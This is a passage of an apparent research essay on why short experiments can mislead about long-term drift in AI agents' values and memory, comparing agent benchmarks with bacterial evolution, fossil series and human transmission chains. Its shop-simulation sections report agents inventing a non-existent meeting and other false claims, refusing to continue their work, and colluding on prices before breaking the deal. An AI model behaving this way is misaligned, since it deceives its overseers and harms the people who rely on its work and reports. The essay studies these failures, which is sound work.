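Suppose the hazard is zero for the first fifty steps and 1 in 1,000 from then on, perhaps because shifts start only when the memory file is long enough to contain contradictions. A million chains of fifty steps would contain no shift. Pooling them would give 50 million shift-free steps and so a maximum hazard of 6 in 100 million. That implies at most a 0.06% chance of a shift in 10,000 steps, when the actual chance would be over 99.99%. A billion more fifty-step chains would lower the bound but not correct it, because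 they would also end before the hazard rises.

A hazard that rises gradually is almost as hard to detect. If it grows in proportion to the step number, from 1 in a million at step 50 to 2 in 10,000 at step 10,000, the chance of a shift over the whole deployment is again 63%. But only one fifty-step chain in 40,000 would contain a shift. A hundred such chains have a 0.25% chance of showing any shift, whereas a single chain of 5,000 steps has a 22% chance. When the hazard rises with the step number, a few long chains are much more useful than many short ones with the same total number of steps.

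A short experiment can also overestimate how many agents will shift over a long deployment. Suppose one agent in a hundred has a 1 in 50 chance of shifting at each step, and the other 99 never shift. Among many fifty-step chains, about 0.64% would contain a shift. An experimenter who assumed that all agents had the same chance of shifting would estimate it at 1.3 in 10,000 per step and predict that 72% of agents would shift within 10,000 steps. Only 1% would, nearly all of them early.

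Butler and Finelli assumed a constant failure rate. In a footnote, they wrote that if the rate changes during a mission, testers have to put the system into a state typical of each point in the mission and test it there. For an agent, that would mean starting some tests from memory files that are already months old. The failure rate can also change for reasons outside the chain, such as when the operator replaces the underlying model.

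### Bursts in a chain of stories

In *Cultural evolution in populations of Large Language Models*, Perez, Léger and colleagues (2024) studied a chain of fifty agents. The first agent wrote a story, and each later agent received the previous story with an instruction to produce a new version. The researchers measured how similar the wording was between every pair of stories. They found that the story changed in bursts, separated by stretches in which the agents passed it on unchanged. From generation 14 to generation 41, the stories stayed in one region of the map that the researchers drew from these similarities.

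An experimenter who saw only those 28 generations would probably have concluded that the chain had converged. However, this was a single chain, and the researchers judged the pattern by eye and described their results as preliminary. The bursts were also too frequent to be good examples of rare shifts. Several bursts in fifty steps imply a hazard of at least a few per cent per step, which an ordinary short experiment can measure. The chain is evidence that models can change suddenly between stable periods, but not that they do so as rarely as once in 10,000 steps.

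### Breakdowns in simulated and real shops

Longer runs have produced more dramatic changes. In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), agents ran a simulated vending machine, starting with $500 and paying a $2 daily fee. An agent had to find suppliers, order stock by email, set prices and collect the money. It saw only the most recent 30,000 tokens of its history but could keep notes. Each model had five runs of up to 2,000 messages.

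Every model had runs that went badly wrong, usually after the same small mistake. A supplier gave an expected delivery date, and that morning the agent assumed the goods had arrived and tried to stock the machine, but the delivery came later in the day and the attempt failed. Waiting a few hours would have solved the problem, but many agents concluded that something serious had happened.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest average final net worth, at $2,218. But in its shortest run, it declared that the business had collapsed and announced its closure. When the daily fee continued, it tried to report the charge to the FBI as a cybercrime. By message 391 it was refusing to go on, and it did not resume work before the run ended at message 1,076. In one o3-mini run, the agent began to describe its tool calls in words instead of making them, and it made no working call in about the last 1,300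 messages.

These cases fit the definition of an abrupt shift fairly well, because the agents changed within a small part of the run and stayed in the new state. Other agents recovered. For example, a Gemini 2.0 Flash agent declared its business a failure at message 245, but more than 800 messages later it noticed the date on an old email, realised that its goods had arrived, and started selling again.

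Running out of memory doesn't seem to explain why the agents failed. Backlund and Petersson compared the day each model's memory filled up with the day its sales stopped, and found a correlation of only 0.17 across nine models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's sales stopped, on average, 51 days after its memory was full, while Claude 3.5 Haiku's stopped 24 days before. There were too few runs to tell whether the risk of failure rose as a run went on for some other reason.

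Longer runs are more likely to reveal such failures. If the chance of a breakdown were 1 in 1,000 per message, 86% of 2,000-message runs would contain at least one, compared with 5% of fifty-message runs. Researchers also need a way to detect the breakdown. Backlund and Petersson read the logs, while *Beyond pass@1* (2026) introduces an automatic detector based on the entropy of an agent's recent tool calls, which measures how unpredictable their sequence is. Such a detector could catch an agent that falls into incoherent loops, but it might well miss one that competently pursues a different goal.

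In *Project Vend*, Anthropic and Andon Labs, the company behind Vending-Bench, then had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small, real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. On 31 March 2025, Claude invented a conversation with a non-existent Andon Labs employee. Overnight, it claimed to have signed a contract in person at the address of the cartoon family the Simpsons. The next morning, it promised to deliver products itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

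When employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes, the agent tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. It then wrote in its notes that it had met the team and learned that someone had modified it, as an April Fool's joke, to believe it was human. No such meeting took place. After giving staff this explanation, the agent returned to normal.

Anthropic did not know what triggered the episode or how the agent recovered, and warned against drawing broad conclusions from one example. If such episodes occur independently at a constant rate, seeing one in a month is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate anywhere from one every three years to more than five a month. The change was temporary, so it was not an abrupt shift in the strict sense. A researcher who tested the agent on 30 March and again on 2 April might have found no difference.

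In a follow-up report, also titled *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic described a second phase of the shop with newer models (Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5), better tools, and a second agent acting as chief executive. The shop had far fewer loss-making weeks, but staff sometimes found in the morning that the two agents had been messaging each other all night, in language that had escalated to "eternal transcendence". Firmer prompts eventually stopped this.

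Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), which covers seven real vending machines, describes similar escalation. The company observed that grandiose language seemed to grow over time as agents responded to themselves and one another, and that in extreme cases they stopped using their tools efficiently. This is one of the few hints from deployed agents that the hazard of a breakdown might rise during a run, but it is only an impression, because the company did not report rates for early and late steps. Not all behavior became less stable. In one deployment, agents worked under a chief-executive agent for months, and Andon Labs never saw them try to overrule or sidestep its decisions.

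Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a later version of the simulation that runs for a full simulated year and adds difficulties such as dishonest suppliers. By August 2026, the main concern had shifted from confusion over deliveries to collusion and broken deals between models. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reported on a year-long contest in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 coordinated their prices by email. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it.

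Better performance suggests that the old breakdowns have become rarer, but the standard test, Vending-Bench 2, scores each model on five runs, which is too few to show that breakdowns are very rare. If a model completes all five without a breakdown, the 95% upper bound on its chance of a breakdown in the next run is 1 − 0.05^(1/5), or 45%.

### How one shift can pass for a random walk

Even if a shift occurs in a short record, the experimenter may misread it. In 1989 the economist Pierre Perron showed that standard tests tend to mistake a stable series with one permanent break for a random walk. He reanalysed 14 long series of American economic data, most of which earlier researchers had classified as random walks. When he allowed for a single break at the crash of 1929, the tests rejected a random walk for 11 of the 14.

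The same thing can happen with an agent. Suppose a trait score varies around 40 for 25 readings, then jumps and varies around 52 for another 25. The noise is 2 points, and the readings within each half are independent, so the true persistence is λ = 0. An experimenter who fits one attractor to all 50 readings will place it near 46. Nearly every reading falls on the same side of 46 as the one before it, so deviations from 46 seem to last a long time.

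The fitted λ is about 0.86, and the Dickey-Fuller ratio is about −1.9. Rejecting a random walk requires a ratio below about −2.9, so the test does not reject it. If the experimenter accepts the random walk, she will estimate a step size of 3.3 points and predict a spread of 330 points after 10,000 steps, on a 100-point scale. The score will actually stay within a few points of 52 until the next shift, and the record gives almost no information about when that will happen.

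She could fit the two halves separately, which would give a λ close to zero in each. But this works only if she has a reason to split the record at that point, such as a logged edit to the agent's self-description. If she searches all fifty readings for the best place to split them, she will often find a convincing break in a true random walk, because random walks also spend long stretches above or below their average. Critics of Perron similarly objected that he had chosen the date of the break knowing the history. Tests that search for the date therefore need a stricter threshold.

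### Many small shifts and one large one

A random walk can itself consist of shifts, provided they are small and frequent. If a shift has probability p at each step, moves the score by J points in a random direction, and nothing pulls the score back, the variance after n steps is

n · p · J²

Rare large shifts and frequent small ones can therefore have the same long-run spread. In every row of the table below, p·J² is 1, so the spread after 10,000 steps is 100 points.

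| Chance of a shift per step | Size of a shift | Fifty-step chains with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| every step | 1 point | 100% |
| 1 in 10 | 3.2 points | 99.5% |
| 1 in 100 | 10 points | 39% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 32 points | 4.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 points | 0.5% |

With shifts at every step or every tenth step, a few dozen short chains are enough to estimate how often the score moves and how far. With one shift in 10,000 steps, an experimenter who runs 100 chains will most likely see no movement and estimate a spread of zero. The formula for the variance after fifty steps gives 50 at all three rates, but at the lowest rate all of that variance comes from one chain in 200.

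The difference is greater when the system has several attractors. Suppose λ is 0.9, each ordinary step adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 point, and another attractor takes over once the score is 20 points away from the first. With ordinary noise alone, the score has a standard deviation of about 2.3 points, so the boundary is almost nine standard deviations away and small steps will practically never reach it. A single jump of 30 points would cross it, and the score would then stay near the new attractor. An experimenter could measure the small steps perfectly in fifty-step chains and still not know how often such jumps occur.

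## Lessons from long records in biology and human transmission

The longest chain that tracks an AI agent's goals has 74 steps, which is too few to test forecasts made from short chains. Biologists have much longer records of laboratory bacteria and fossil animals. With these, one can make a forecast using only the early part of a record, then compare it with what happened next.

### Bacteria that kept improving

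In 1988 Richard Lenski founded twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from a single strain. Each day, a researcher moves one per cent of each culture into fresh medium containing a little glucose, which lets the bacteria multiply a hundredfold in about 6.6 generations. Every 500 generations, the laboratory freezes a sample that it can later revive. To measure fitness, researchers grow an evolved population together with its ancestor and divide the evolved population's growth rate by the ancestor's, so the ancestor has a fitness of 1.

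Fitness rose quickly at first and then more and more slowly, as if it were approaching a ceiling. A biologist in the late 1990s, according to *Microbial Experimental Evolution*, might have expected the populations to reach their best possible fitness within a few thousand generations. In 2013 Michael Wiser, Noah Ribeck and Lenski used data from 50,000 generations to compare two formulas for a slowing rise, one with a ceiling and one without. Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015), in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, give the fitted versions, where w is fitness and t is the number of generations:

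hyperbolic curve: w = 1 + 0.7007·t / (t + 4431)

power law: w = (0.00515·t + 1)^0.095

The hyperbolic curve can never rise above 1.70. The power law passes that value at about generation 52,000 and keeps going, though very slowly.

| Generation | Hyperbolic curve | Power law |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1.37 | 1.37 |
| 10,000 | 1.49 | 1.46 |
| 20,000 | 1.57 | 1.55 |
| 40,000 | 1.63 | 1.66 |
| 60,000 | 1.65 | 1.72 |
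| 1,000,000 | 1.70 | 2.25 |

From generation 5,000 to 40,000, the power-law and hyperbolic curves are never more than about 2% apart. Both fitted the data well, but the power law fitted better. The difference was clearer when Wiser and his co-authors used only the early data, such as the first 20,000 generations, to predict the rest. The power law predicted the later gains accurately, while the hyperbolic curve consistently underestimated them.

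The hyperbolic curve has a ceiling built into its formula, so a biologist who had fitted only that curve would have found a ceiling whatever the bacteria did. The straight-line fits to retelling chains have a similar limitation, since they produce a stable end point whenever the slope is between −1 and 1.

Lenski and colleagues then tested both formulas on new data. They measured nine of the populations at generations 40,000, 50,000 and 60,000, about 40 times at each point. The hyperbolic curve predicted a gain of 1.3% over these 20,000 generations and the power law a gain of 3.9%. The actual gain was 5.1%, with no detectable slowing in the second half. Even the power law predicted too little, by a margin that was just statistically significant. They needed the repeats because single measurements of the gain typically varied by 3 to 6 percentage points, more than the difference between the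 two predictions.

Other work confirms that the shape of a slowing curve is weak evidence about its cause. *The impact of macroscopic epistasis on long-term evolutionary dynamics* (2014) tested several models of how mutations interact against the same experiment's record. The slowing rise in fitness did little to distinguish the models, including ones in which mutations do not interact directly. *Power law fitness landscapes and their ability to predict fitness* fitted competing models to yeast that had evolved for about 500 generations. One dataset contained 230 strains, but even that many short chains could not rule out any of the models, and a model with saturation did almost as well as a power law.

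The choice of measure can also make fitness appear to level off. Fitness can be calculated per generation or per daily growth cycle. In *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments*, Fink and Manhart (2026) constructed a scenario in which the per-cycle measure levels off early while the per-generation measure keeps rising. In Lenski's actual data, both measures gave the same long-term trend, but which population was fittest depended on the measure.

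### Citrate use in one population of twelve

The bacteria's medium has always contained citrate at about twelve times the concentration of glucose, but the original strain could not feed on citrate. *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018) reports that one of the twelve populations evolved this ability after about 31,500 generations. By generation 33,000, descendants that could use all of the citrate dominated the population. If each daily transfer counts as a step, the change came after about 4,800 steps, whereas a fifty-step record would have ended at generation 330.

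After 2,000 generations without a citrate user in any of the twelve populations, the rule of three would have put an upper bound of about 1.25 in 10,000 per generation on the hazard. That bound would have been correct but almost useless, because a hazard that high would produce an average of seven or eight such changes per population in 60,000 generations.

In 2008 Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski tested whether the hazard had stayed constant. They revived bacteria frozen at different times and let them evolve again. With a constant hazard, citrate users should have been equally likely to reappear from any sample. They rarely reappeared, but did so more often from later samples and never from bacteria frozen before generation 20,000.

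Leon and colleagues found part of the explanation by adding the first citrate mutation, which activates a gene for taking up citrate, to bacteria from many points in the population's history. In the original strain the mutation seemed to raise fitness by about 1%, but bacteria with more beneficial mutations would have driven its carriers extinct. In 11 of 23 later strains the mutation was harmful, and in five of these it lowered fitness by more than 20%. Further mutations then restored the benefit. Adaptation had slowed by then, so a slightly fitter cell had a better chance of surviving.

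The hazard therefore depended on earlier mutations and on competition. It was low at the start, probably fell further in some lineages, and rose only after thousands of generations. None of this is visible in the average fitness curve. Lenski and colleagues had to leave the citrate users out of their fitness study because the standard test does not work on them, so their average omits the population that changed most.

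Minnich and Hovde (2025), in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, acknowledge that no other population in the experiment has evolved citrate use in another 20 years, but they criticize the emphasis on historical accident. Their laboratory reported in 2016 that *E. coli* could evolve the same ability within about 100 generations in a medium that strongly favoured it. This is a good reason not to treat 31,500 generations as the natural waiting time for the change. It also means that a hazard measured under one set of conditions may be far too low or too high for another.

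A later event in the same population shows how long a system can look settled before it changes again. Some bacteria could not use citrate and continued to live on glucose and on substances that the citrate users released. *Replaying Evolution to Test the Cause of Extinction of One Ecotype* (Turner, Blount and Lenski, 2015) reports that they coexisted with the citrate users for more than 10,000 generations before dying out.

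### Sorting fossil records into three patterns

Palaeontologists have their own version of the three patterns of drift: a trait such as shell width can change steadily in one direction, follow a random walk, or fluctuate around a fixed value, which they call stasis. For years they classified fossil series by eye and often disagreed about the same data. *Evolutionary Patterns in Fossil Lineages* describes how Gene Hunt replaced these judgements with statistical models. In a 2007 survey of 251 series from 53 lineages, he found that 5% fitted directional change best, 49% a random walk and 46% stasis.

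These shares depend partly on how much data each series contains. The shortest series had six samples and the longest 114. Hunt used a score called AICc, which penalises models for extra parameters, more heavily when the series is short. His random walk has one parameter and the other two models have two. With six samples, a two-parameter model scores better only if it makes the data at least 12 times as probable as the random walk does. With 114 samples, a factor of 2.8 is enough. A short series therefore tends to count as a random walk unless the evidence for another model is strong.

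The time a series covers has a different effect. In a 2015 survey of 709 series, Hunt and two co-authors found that stasis was the best-fitting model less often in series that covered more time. Many traits that look stable over a short period may therefore have changed over a longer one. Researchers also disagree about what counts as stable. *Punctuated equilibria from 2008 to 2023* argues that the studies most unfavourable to the theory of long stasis and rapid change are the ones that most altered the definition of stasis.

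The three models compared in the 2007 survey did not include slow convergence. Hunt modelled stasis as independent noise around a fixed value, which corresponds to a persistence of λ = 0. A trait with λ = 0.95 returns to its average too slowly to look like independent noise, so a short series of it could easily be classified as a random walk. The 49% share is therefore not evidence that half of the traits would have drifted without limit.

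A single jump is also hard to identify. One research team described pulses of change in the number of body rings in a trilobite, an extinct sea animal, while another palaeontologist cited the same data as an example of gradual change. When Hunt compared four models, a single jump received about 50% of the support, a random walk 38% and steady directional change 12%. Even a record of about two million years doesn't clearly distinguish a jump from a random walk.

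Hunt's best case for convergence comes from a fossil lake bed that preserved about 5,000 stickleback, small fish that gradually lost much of their armour. The layers are fine enough to follow the change at intervals of 250 years. Earlier tests for a steady trend found none. Hunt and his co-workers compared a random walk with a model in which the fish evolved quickly towards an optimum and then levelled off, and the second model had more than 99% of the support. The record was unusually informative because it started with fish far from the optimum and had many closely spaced samples from their approach to it. Hunt notes that the same change would have looked like a sudden jump if the samples had been further apart.

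Gaps in the record can also make a steady trend look like a sudden change. In simulations from *Identification of the Mode of Evolution in Incomplete Carbonate Successions*, missing layers of rock made directional change look like long stability followed by a jump. The length of the longest gap mattered more than the total amount of missing time. The usual statistical tests often failed to identify the true pattern even when the record was complete. A month without measurements could likewise make a gradual change in an agent's values look abrupt.

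Measurement error adds to the difficulty. In Hunt's data, it accounted for an average of 44% of the variation. *A Critical Look at Directional Random Walk Modeling of Sparse Fossil Data* (Ergon, 2026) found that, with realistic errors, a random walk's step size is extremely hard to estimate. The estimated variance of the steps often comes out negative, so an analyst has to set it to zero. This turns the random walk into a straight line with measurement errors around it.

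### A million years within bounds

Over longer periods, extrapolations about evolution have been wrong in both directions. In 2011 Josef Uyeda and co-workers combined measurements of body size in living vertebrates, fossils and related species. *Extinction and the temporal distribution of macroevolutionary bursts* summarises this line of work. Body size can change rapidly for a few generations, but it then changes relatively slowly for more than a million years before bursts of much larger divergence.

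Conclusions about how body size evolves depend on which stretch of time the record covers, even if every measurement is accurate. A biologist who extrapolated from a few generations would have predicted far too much change, while one with a record of half a million years might have concluded that body size stays within fixed limits and so predicted too little.

A later study, *Convergence in the size and frequency of macroevolutionary peak-shifts*, describes the usual explanation. For up to about a million years, natural selection keeps a species near an optimum that moves within a small range. Over longer periods, rare, large shifts in the optimum make species diverge. This is the mixture of convergence and abrupt shifts described earlier for agents. The evidence is weaker because the pattern comes from combining many species and several kinds of data, since nobody followed one lineage for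 millions of years.

### Human chains of about ten people

In psychology, short records are easier to find than long ones. A laboratory transmission chain usually has about ten people. *Cultural evolution of systematically structured behaviour in a non-human primate* describes a common version, in which they pass on a small invented language that starts as random names for pictures.

The chains are so short partly because every step needs a new person. A hundred chains of ten people require 1,000 participants, and a single chain of 10,000 steps would require 10,000. In *Experimental assessment of capacities for cumulative culture*, Caldwell, Atkinson and colleagues (2019) point to serious logistical problems with such experiments, especially with groups that are hard to recruit in large numbers, such as young children.

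Traditions can last for hundreds of years, and several researchers doubt that ten-person chains are a good model of them. Helena Miton and Mathieu Charbonneau argued in 2018 that laboratory tasks are often so simple that one person could solve them alone, given enough time. Performance may then improve along a chain without the gradual accumulation that the experiment was designed to study. They also objected to measuring the result on a single scale, which hides other ways a tradition could vary.

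Olivier Morin's 2016 book *How Traditions Live and Die* emphasises that people encounter a lasting tradition many times. A child may hear a rhyme from dozens of other children and use one version to correct another. In a telephone game, each person has only one source, so a line that one person forgets is lost to everyone after them. Extrapolating from such a chain would make traditions seem more fragile than they are.

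Experiments support the view that the arrangement matters. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs* reviews chains in which participants passed on paper aeroplanes, hand-axes and baskets. Improvement from one person to the next was more likely when participants could teach or talk to each other, and when groups were larger or partially connected. A result from a single chain of people who imitate without talking may therefore not hold for the same task in a community. *Using Experimental Research Designs to Explore the Scope of Cumulative Culture* defends simplified experiments as a way to compare conditions, but urges caution about applying their results outside the laboratory. By that standard, a ten-person chain is better suited to testing whether teaching helps than to predicting what a tradition will look like after 300 years.

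### Limits of the comparison with AI agents

An agent with a memory file changes differently from a population of bacteria. In Lenski's flasks, millions of cells compete, and a mutation spreads if its carriers leave more descendants. A single agent has one set of notes and no competing copies, so a bad entry can stay in the file for months. The model that edits the file can also rewrite many lines at once in response to what it has read, whereas mutations arise without regard to their effects.

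Selection also pushes fitness upward, so the bacteria in Lenski's experiment were almost certain to improve, and the open question was whether they would stop. An agent's values have no comparable upward direction, so the power law from that experiment is a poor model of how they drift. Self-training with a filter that keeps only the best outputs is closer to natural selection, but a developer chooses the filter and can change it between rounds.

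The biological cases are not a random sample of forecasts. Citrate use became famous partly because it was unexpected, while other short records predicted the future well. For example, a power law fitted to the first 20,000 generations gave good forecasts of later fitness. The cases show that extrapolating from a short record can fail badly, but they can't be used to estimate how often it fails for AI agents. They also don't provide a hazard rate. Up to generation 60,000, Lenski's populations produced one shift to citrate use in about 690,000 generations of combined evolution. That average would be a poor forecast even for the same bacteria in the same medium, because when the laboratory replayed evolution from frozen samples, the results depended on when each sample had been frozen.

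## Why a deployment is more than a longer run of the same chain

A deployment can drift either more or less than a longer run of the same chain experiment would. When Lenski's laboratory replayed evolution from frozen bacteria, early and late samples of the same population behaved differently because earlier mutations had changed what later ones could do. An AI agent's history can have a similar effect. Its notes grow, it may edit its own instructions, and its operator may give it new work or replace the underlying model. Other parts of a deployment limit drift, and many chain experiments leave them out.

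### The uniform-rule assumption

Most of the extrapolations so far use the same step size s, persistence λ and hazard p for every step, which is correct only for a uniform chain. If these numbers vary, the formulas become

variance of a random walk = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

share of the starting gap left = λ₁ · λ₂ · … · λₙ

chance of no shift = (1 − p₁) · (1 − p₂) · … · (1 − pₙ)

A fifty-step chain provides evidence about only the first fifty steps of a deployment. Suppose an agent's values follow a random walk, with one step of size s at each nightly memory review. If the step size stays constant, the typical distance from the start after a year is 19s. If the step size doubles after the fiftieth night, the distance is 36s, and if it halves, the distance is 11s. A fifty-step experiment could not distinguish these cases, because the first fifty nights are the same in all three.

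Zhu and colleagues write one step of an agent's memory as

M(t+1) = U(M(t), H(t); θ)

Here M(t) is the memory before the current session, H(t) is that session's dialogue, U is the procedure that writes the memory, and θ is that procedure's settings, including the model and its prompts. A retelling chain has no H, because its only input is the previous text. An agent's owner supplies new input every day. If her work changes, the agent's notes will change too, even if U and θ stay the same.

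Counting the task, model and prompt as part of the state would make the process uniform again, but it would not help with extrapolation, because a fifty-step record of one model doing one kind of work contains no information about what happens when the model or the work changes.

### Anchors

An anchor is anything that keeps its original content and influences every new step. The model's weights are an anchor if nobody retrains them. The system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions, is also an anchor if the agent reads it at the start of each session and cannot change it. A retelling chain also has fixed weights and a fixed instruction, but the original text is available only at the first step.

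Suppose that an agent's behaviour is a mixture of an anchor a and its own notes x, with weight w on the anchor. If the agent then writes notes that reflect this behaviour, with a random error e, the next state is

x(t+1) = w·a + (1 − w)·x(t) + e

This is the convergence formula with the attractor at a and λ = 1 − w. An anchor with a weight of only 1% gives λ = 0.99. An experimenter who leaves out the anchor and assumes a random walk could therefore overestimate the spread after 10,000 steps by a factor of 14.

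The self-training experiments by Roe and colleagues offer some support for the idea that anchors limit drift, since restarting each cycle from the initial model mostly stopped traits from growing. Similarly, the simulated people in Atif and colleagues' study kept their assigned profiles from one conversation to the next, and only 2% to 7% drifted after repeated conversations. However, they averaged fewer than seven conversations each, too few to reveal slow drift.

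Lam and colleagues propose a stronger anchor, an unchangeable log of everything the agent has observed. In their example, a user says he likes mildly spicy food. After several rounds of summarising, the memory records that he loves very spicy food, and the agent suggests ghost pepper wings. With the log, the software can go back to the original remark and correct the memory.

If each step adds an error of at most ε, the drift after T steps can reach T·ε without corrections, but only about N·ε if the software corrects the memory every N steps. For nightly reviews, a weekly correction would lower the maximum drift after a year from 365 ε to about 7 ε. If the errors were random, with a typical size of s, instead of all pointing the same way, the weekly correction would lower the typical drift from 19 s to 2.6 s.

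The proof assumes that each correction succeeds, apart from a small error that does not grow over time. Lam and colleagues have not tested the design in an experiment. The log also cannot correct drift that comes from the observations. If an owner praises haste every day for a year, the log will accurately record that praise. A strict anchor can also block legitimate changes, such as a user's new address.

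An anchor may also have little influence when the agent can read it. Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Identity Is More Than Recall*, gave agents an identity file that the software reloaded in every new session. The file included the name of the agent's immediate predecessor, among other facts. When asked directly, the agents named the predecessor in all 48 tests, which covered sixteen invented profiles and three model configurations. When asked to describe who they were and where they came from, they named it in only one of 48.

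The wording of the question explains part of this gap. In a follow-up with eight profiles, the number of complete answers rose from none to seven when the question listed the details wanted. But a developer who relies on an identity file needs the file to influence the agent when nobody is asking about it.

### Forgetting over 50 to 200 sessions

The best evidence on how accumulating memory changes an agent comes from AgingBench. Zhu and colleagues tested ten memory systems with six models in more than 400 runs. In the main runs, a simulated user mentioned facts such as a library membership number during the first eight sessions. Later sessions added similar facts about other people. At ten points between sessions 8 and 50, the agent answered questions about the user's facts, and a program checked the answers against a key.

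Zhu and colleagues distinguish four ways in which an agent's memory can fail:

- **Compression:** the system loses a fact when it writes or shortens its memory.
- **Interference:** the fact is still stored, but similar ones crowd it out, so the agent might give the number of the user's cousin.
- **Revision:** the agent keeps using an old value after the user has changed it.
- **Maintenance:** an event such as the replacement of the model removes something the agent had stored.

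Compression and interference get worse as the history grows, while revision and maintenance failures follow particular events. Revision can fail even when the model has all the evidence it needs. In *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Flash had that evidence but still failed 36 of 306 questions, and judge models attributed 16 of these failures to outdated information.

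In AgingBench, accuracy generally declined over the run, but by how much depended on both the memory system and the model. The table shows the share of correct answers about the user's facts at session 8 and session 50.

| Memory system | GPT-4o mini | GPT-6 Luna | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history in the prompt | 93% → 8% | 100% → 94% | 97% → 97% |
| Search through the raw history | 95% → 58% | 99% → 62% | 98% → 69% |
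| Notebook that the model edits | 48% → 19% | 90% → 87% | 97% → 92% |
| Latest session plus a summary of older ones | 52% → 7% | 49% → 2% | 91% → 8% |

Stronger models almost eliminated the decline when they read the whole history or kept their own notebook. They helped much less when they saw only what a search retrieved, and they did not prevent losses from a summary with a strict word limit. A short test at the start could be misleading, because at session 8 Claude Haiku 5.5 answered more than 90% of questions correctly with all four systems.

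Some declines began only once the history outgrew a fixed limit. In runs of 200 sessions, Zhu and colleagues varied how often the user changed a detail, such as where she worked. Agents that searched the raw history gave the current value 97% of the time when the detail had gone through six versions, 96% with ten, 53% with 20 and 32% with 30. Each search returned only a limited number of passages, and once the old versions outnumbered them, the current one often didn't appear. An experiment that stopped at ten versions would have shown almost no decline.

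One case shows how a gradual process can produce a sudden loss. A user mentioned her favourite cosmetics brand in session 4, and a summarising memory still held it at session 30. As the summary grew, the line about the brand moved from 40% of the way through the text to 93%. In the next few sessions the summary exceeded its word limit, and the software cut off the end, including the line about the brand. The chance of losing this fact in any given session was low at first and rose as the line approached the end.

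In another run, an agent that edited its own notebook deleted 86 notes in a single update after session 24 and kept five. The deleted notes included the brand, and in later sessions the agent confidently named brands that other people liked.

AgingBench measures factual reliability, so applying its results to values requires an inference. The inference is reasonable for a value that exists only as a note, such as a user's request that the agent check with her before spending money. A summary could drop that note as easily as it could drop the name of a cosmetics brand. But many of an agent's values come from its training or from a system prompt that it reads every session, and losing a note would not remove those. Losing a note might even bring the agent closer to the model's default values. The benchmark's conversations were also synthetic, and Zhu and colleagues did not compare their results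 with records from deployed agents.

In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) found evidence that stored notes can change how a model acts. They gave models notes about a user's private life and then an unrelated professional task. In one case, a user's habit of skimming novels led an agent to choose quick instead of thorough validation before merging a large product catalogue. Across 105 scenarios and eight models, such notes changed 38% to 83% of the important settings for the worse, compared with 5% to 12% for neutral notes, even though the weights were the same in both conditions.

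The scenarios were worst cases that the researchers had refined over several rounds to produce as much drift as possible, so they do not show how often ordinary notes have this effect. They still help in judging whether a growing memory might slow drift by making each new note less important.

A short chain would be an excellent guide to a long deployment if the agent acted on the average of all its notes and each new note repeated that average with a random error. The hundredth note would then move the average by only a hundredth of its error. The typical drift would never exceed about 0.8 times the typical size of one error, and almost all of it would happen in the first fifty steps. But Dabas and colleagues found that even a small proportion of biased notes could produce nearly the maximum effect. An agent that reacts this strongly to a few notes is not averaging them, so a note written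 in month ten could matter as much as one written on the first day.

### Replacing the model behind the memory

When an operator installs a new model, the agent keeps its old notes, but the new model now reads and rewrites them. This can change both λ and the attractor m in the convergence formula. An agent that had settled around one level may then start moving towards another. With λ = 0.9 and nightly reviews, it would cover half the distance in a week and almost all of it in the three months before the next quarterly replacement. A chain run on the first model would have measured only the first of the year's four levels.

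Zhu and colleagues tested model replacement directly. At session 30, they replaced the model that wrote the memory but kept the model that read it and answered the questions. They compared how many stored facts survived to session 50 in this run and in an otherwise identical run without the replacement.

The effect of switching models depended on which model came first. When GPT-6 Luna took over a notebook from GPT-4o mini, 21 percentage points more of the stored facts survived than without the switch. When GPT-4o mini took over from GPT-6 Luna, 18 points fewer survived. Results varied greatly across the 18 simulated histories, with standard deviations of 30 and 25 points, but both averages are about three standard errors from zero. Switching models hardly affected memories that agents search instead of rewriting.

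A newer model can also do worse. When Claude Haiku 5.5 took over from Claude Haiku 4.5 in the system that keeps the latest session and a summary of older ones, the share of facts that survived was 64 points lower. The newer model also lost more facts when it ran this system from the start, so it appears to have handled the old notes the way it handles its own. How a model writes memory can therefore matter more than its general ability. Replacing the model could similarly change how an agent summarises its values, but this experiment did not test that.

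### Identity edits and early deaths in MicroVerse

MicroVerse, the simulation in which 25 agents compete for water, combines an anchor with self-edited text. Each agent has a fixed original profile, which serves as the anchor, and a current profile that it may revise when it reflects. Both list its values, moral boundaries, personality and goals, and the agent sees both before every action. Ng and colleagues point out that showing both profiles keeps the original in view but may also suggest to the agent that it is supposed to change. The anchor could therefore prompt some of the revisions it might be expected to prevent.

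In the three 40-tick runs described earlier, agents revised their profiles a total of only eight times. The table shows when the first revisions came and how many agents survived at each reflection threshold.

| Importance needed for a reflection | Revisions | Average tick of first revision | Survivors out of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 5 | 18.6 | 12 |
| 80 | 2 | 27.0 | 17 |
| 150 | 1 | 35.0 | 10 |

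A lower threshold led to more and earlier revisions, as expected, since it allowed more reflections. The numbers are too small to show whether it also changed the direction of the revisions. All the agents used the same model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and the longer experiment had only three runs for each level of water scarcity. The researchers measured what agents wrote about themselves, which might not match how they acted.

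Many agents died before they could change. The water trader Hale died before his first reflection in six of nine longer runs, but in one run he lived long enough to revise his identity five times. Ng and colleagues had predicted that scarcity would erode moral boundaries. In the first set of longer runs, nine of the 25 agents changed their boundaries when water was easiest to get, and four did at each of the two harsher levels. Three agents survived to the end in the easiest condition and none did in the others, so scarcity may have reduced changes by shortening the agents' lives.

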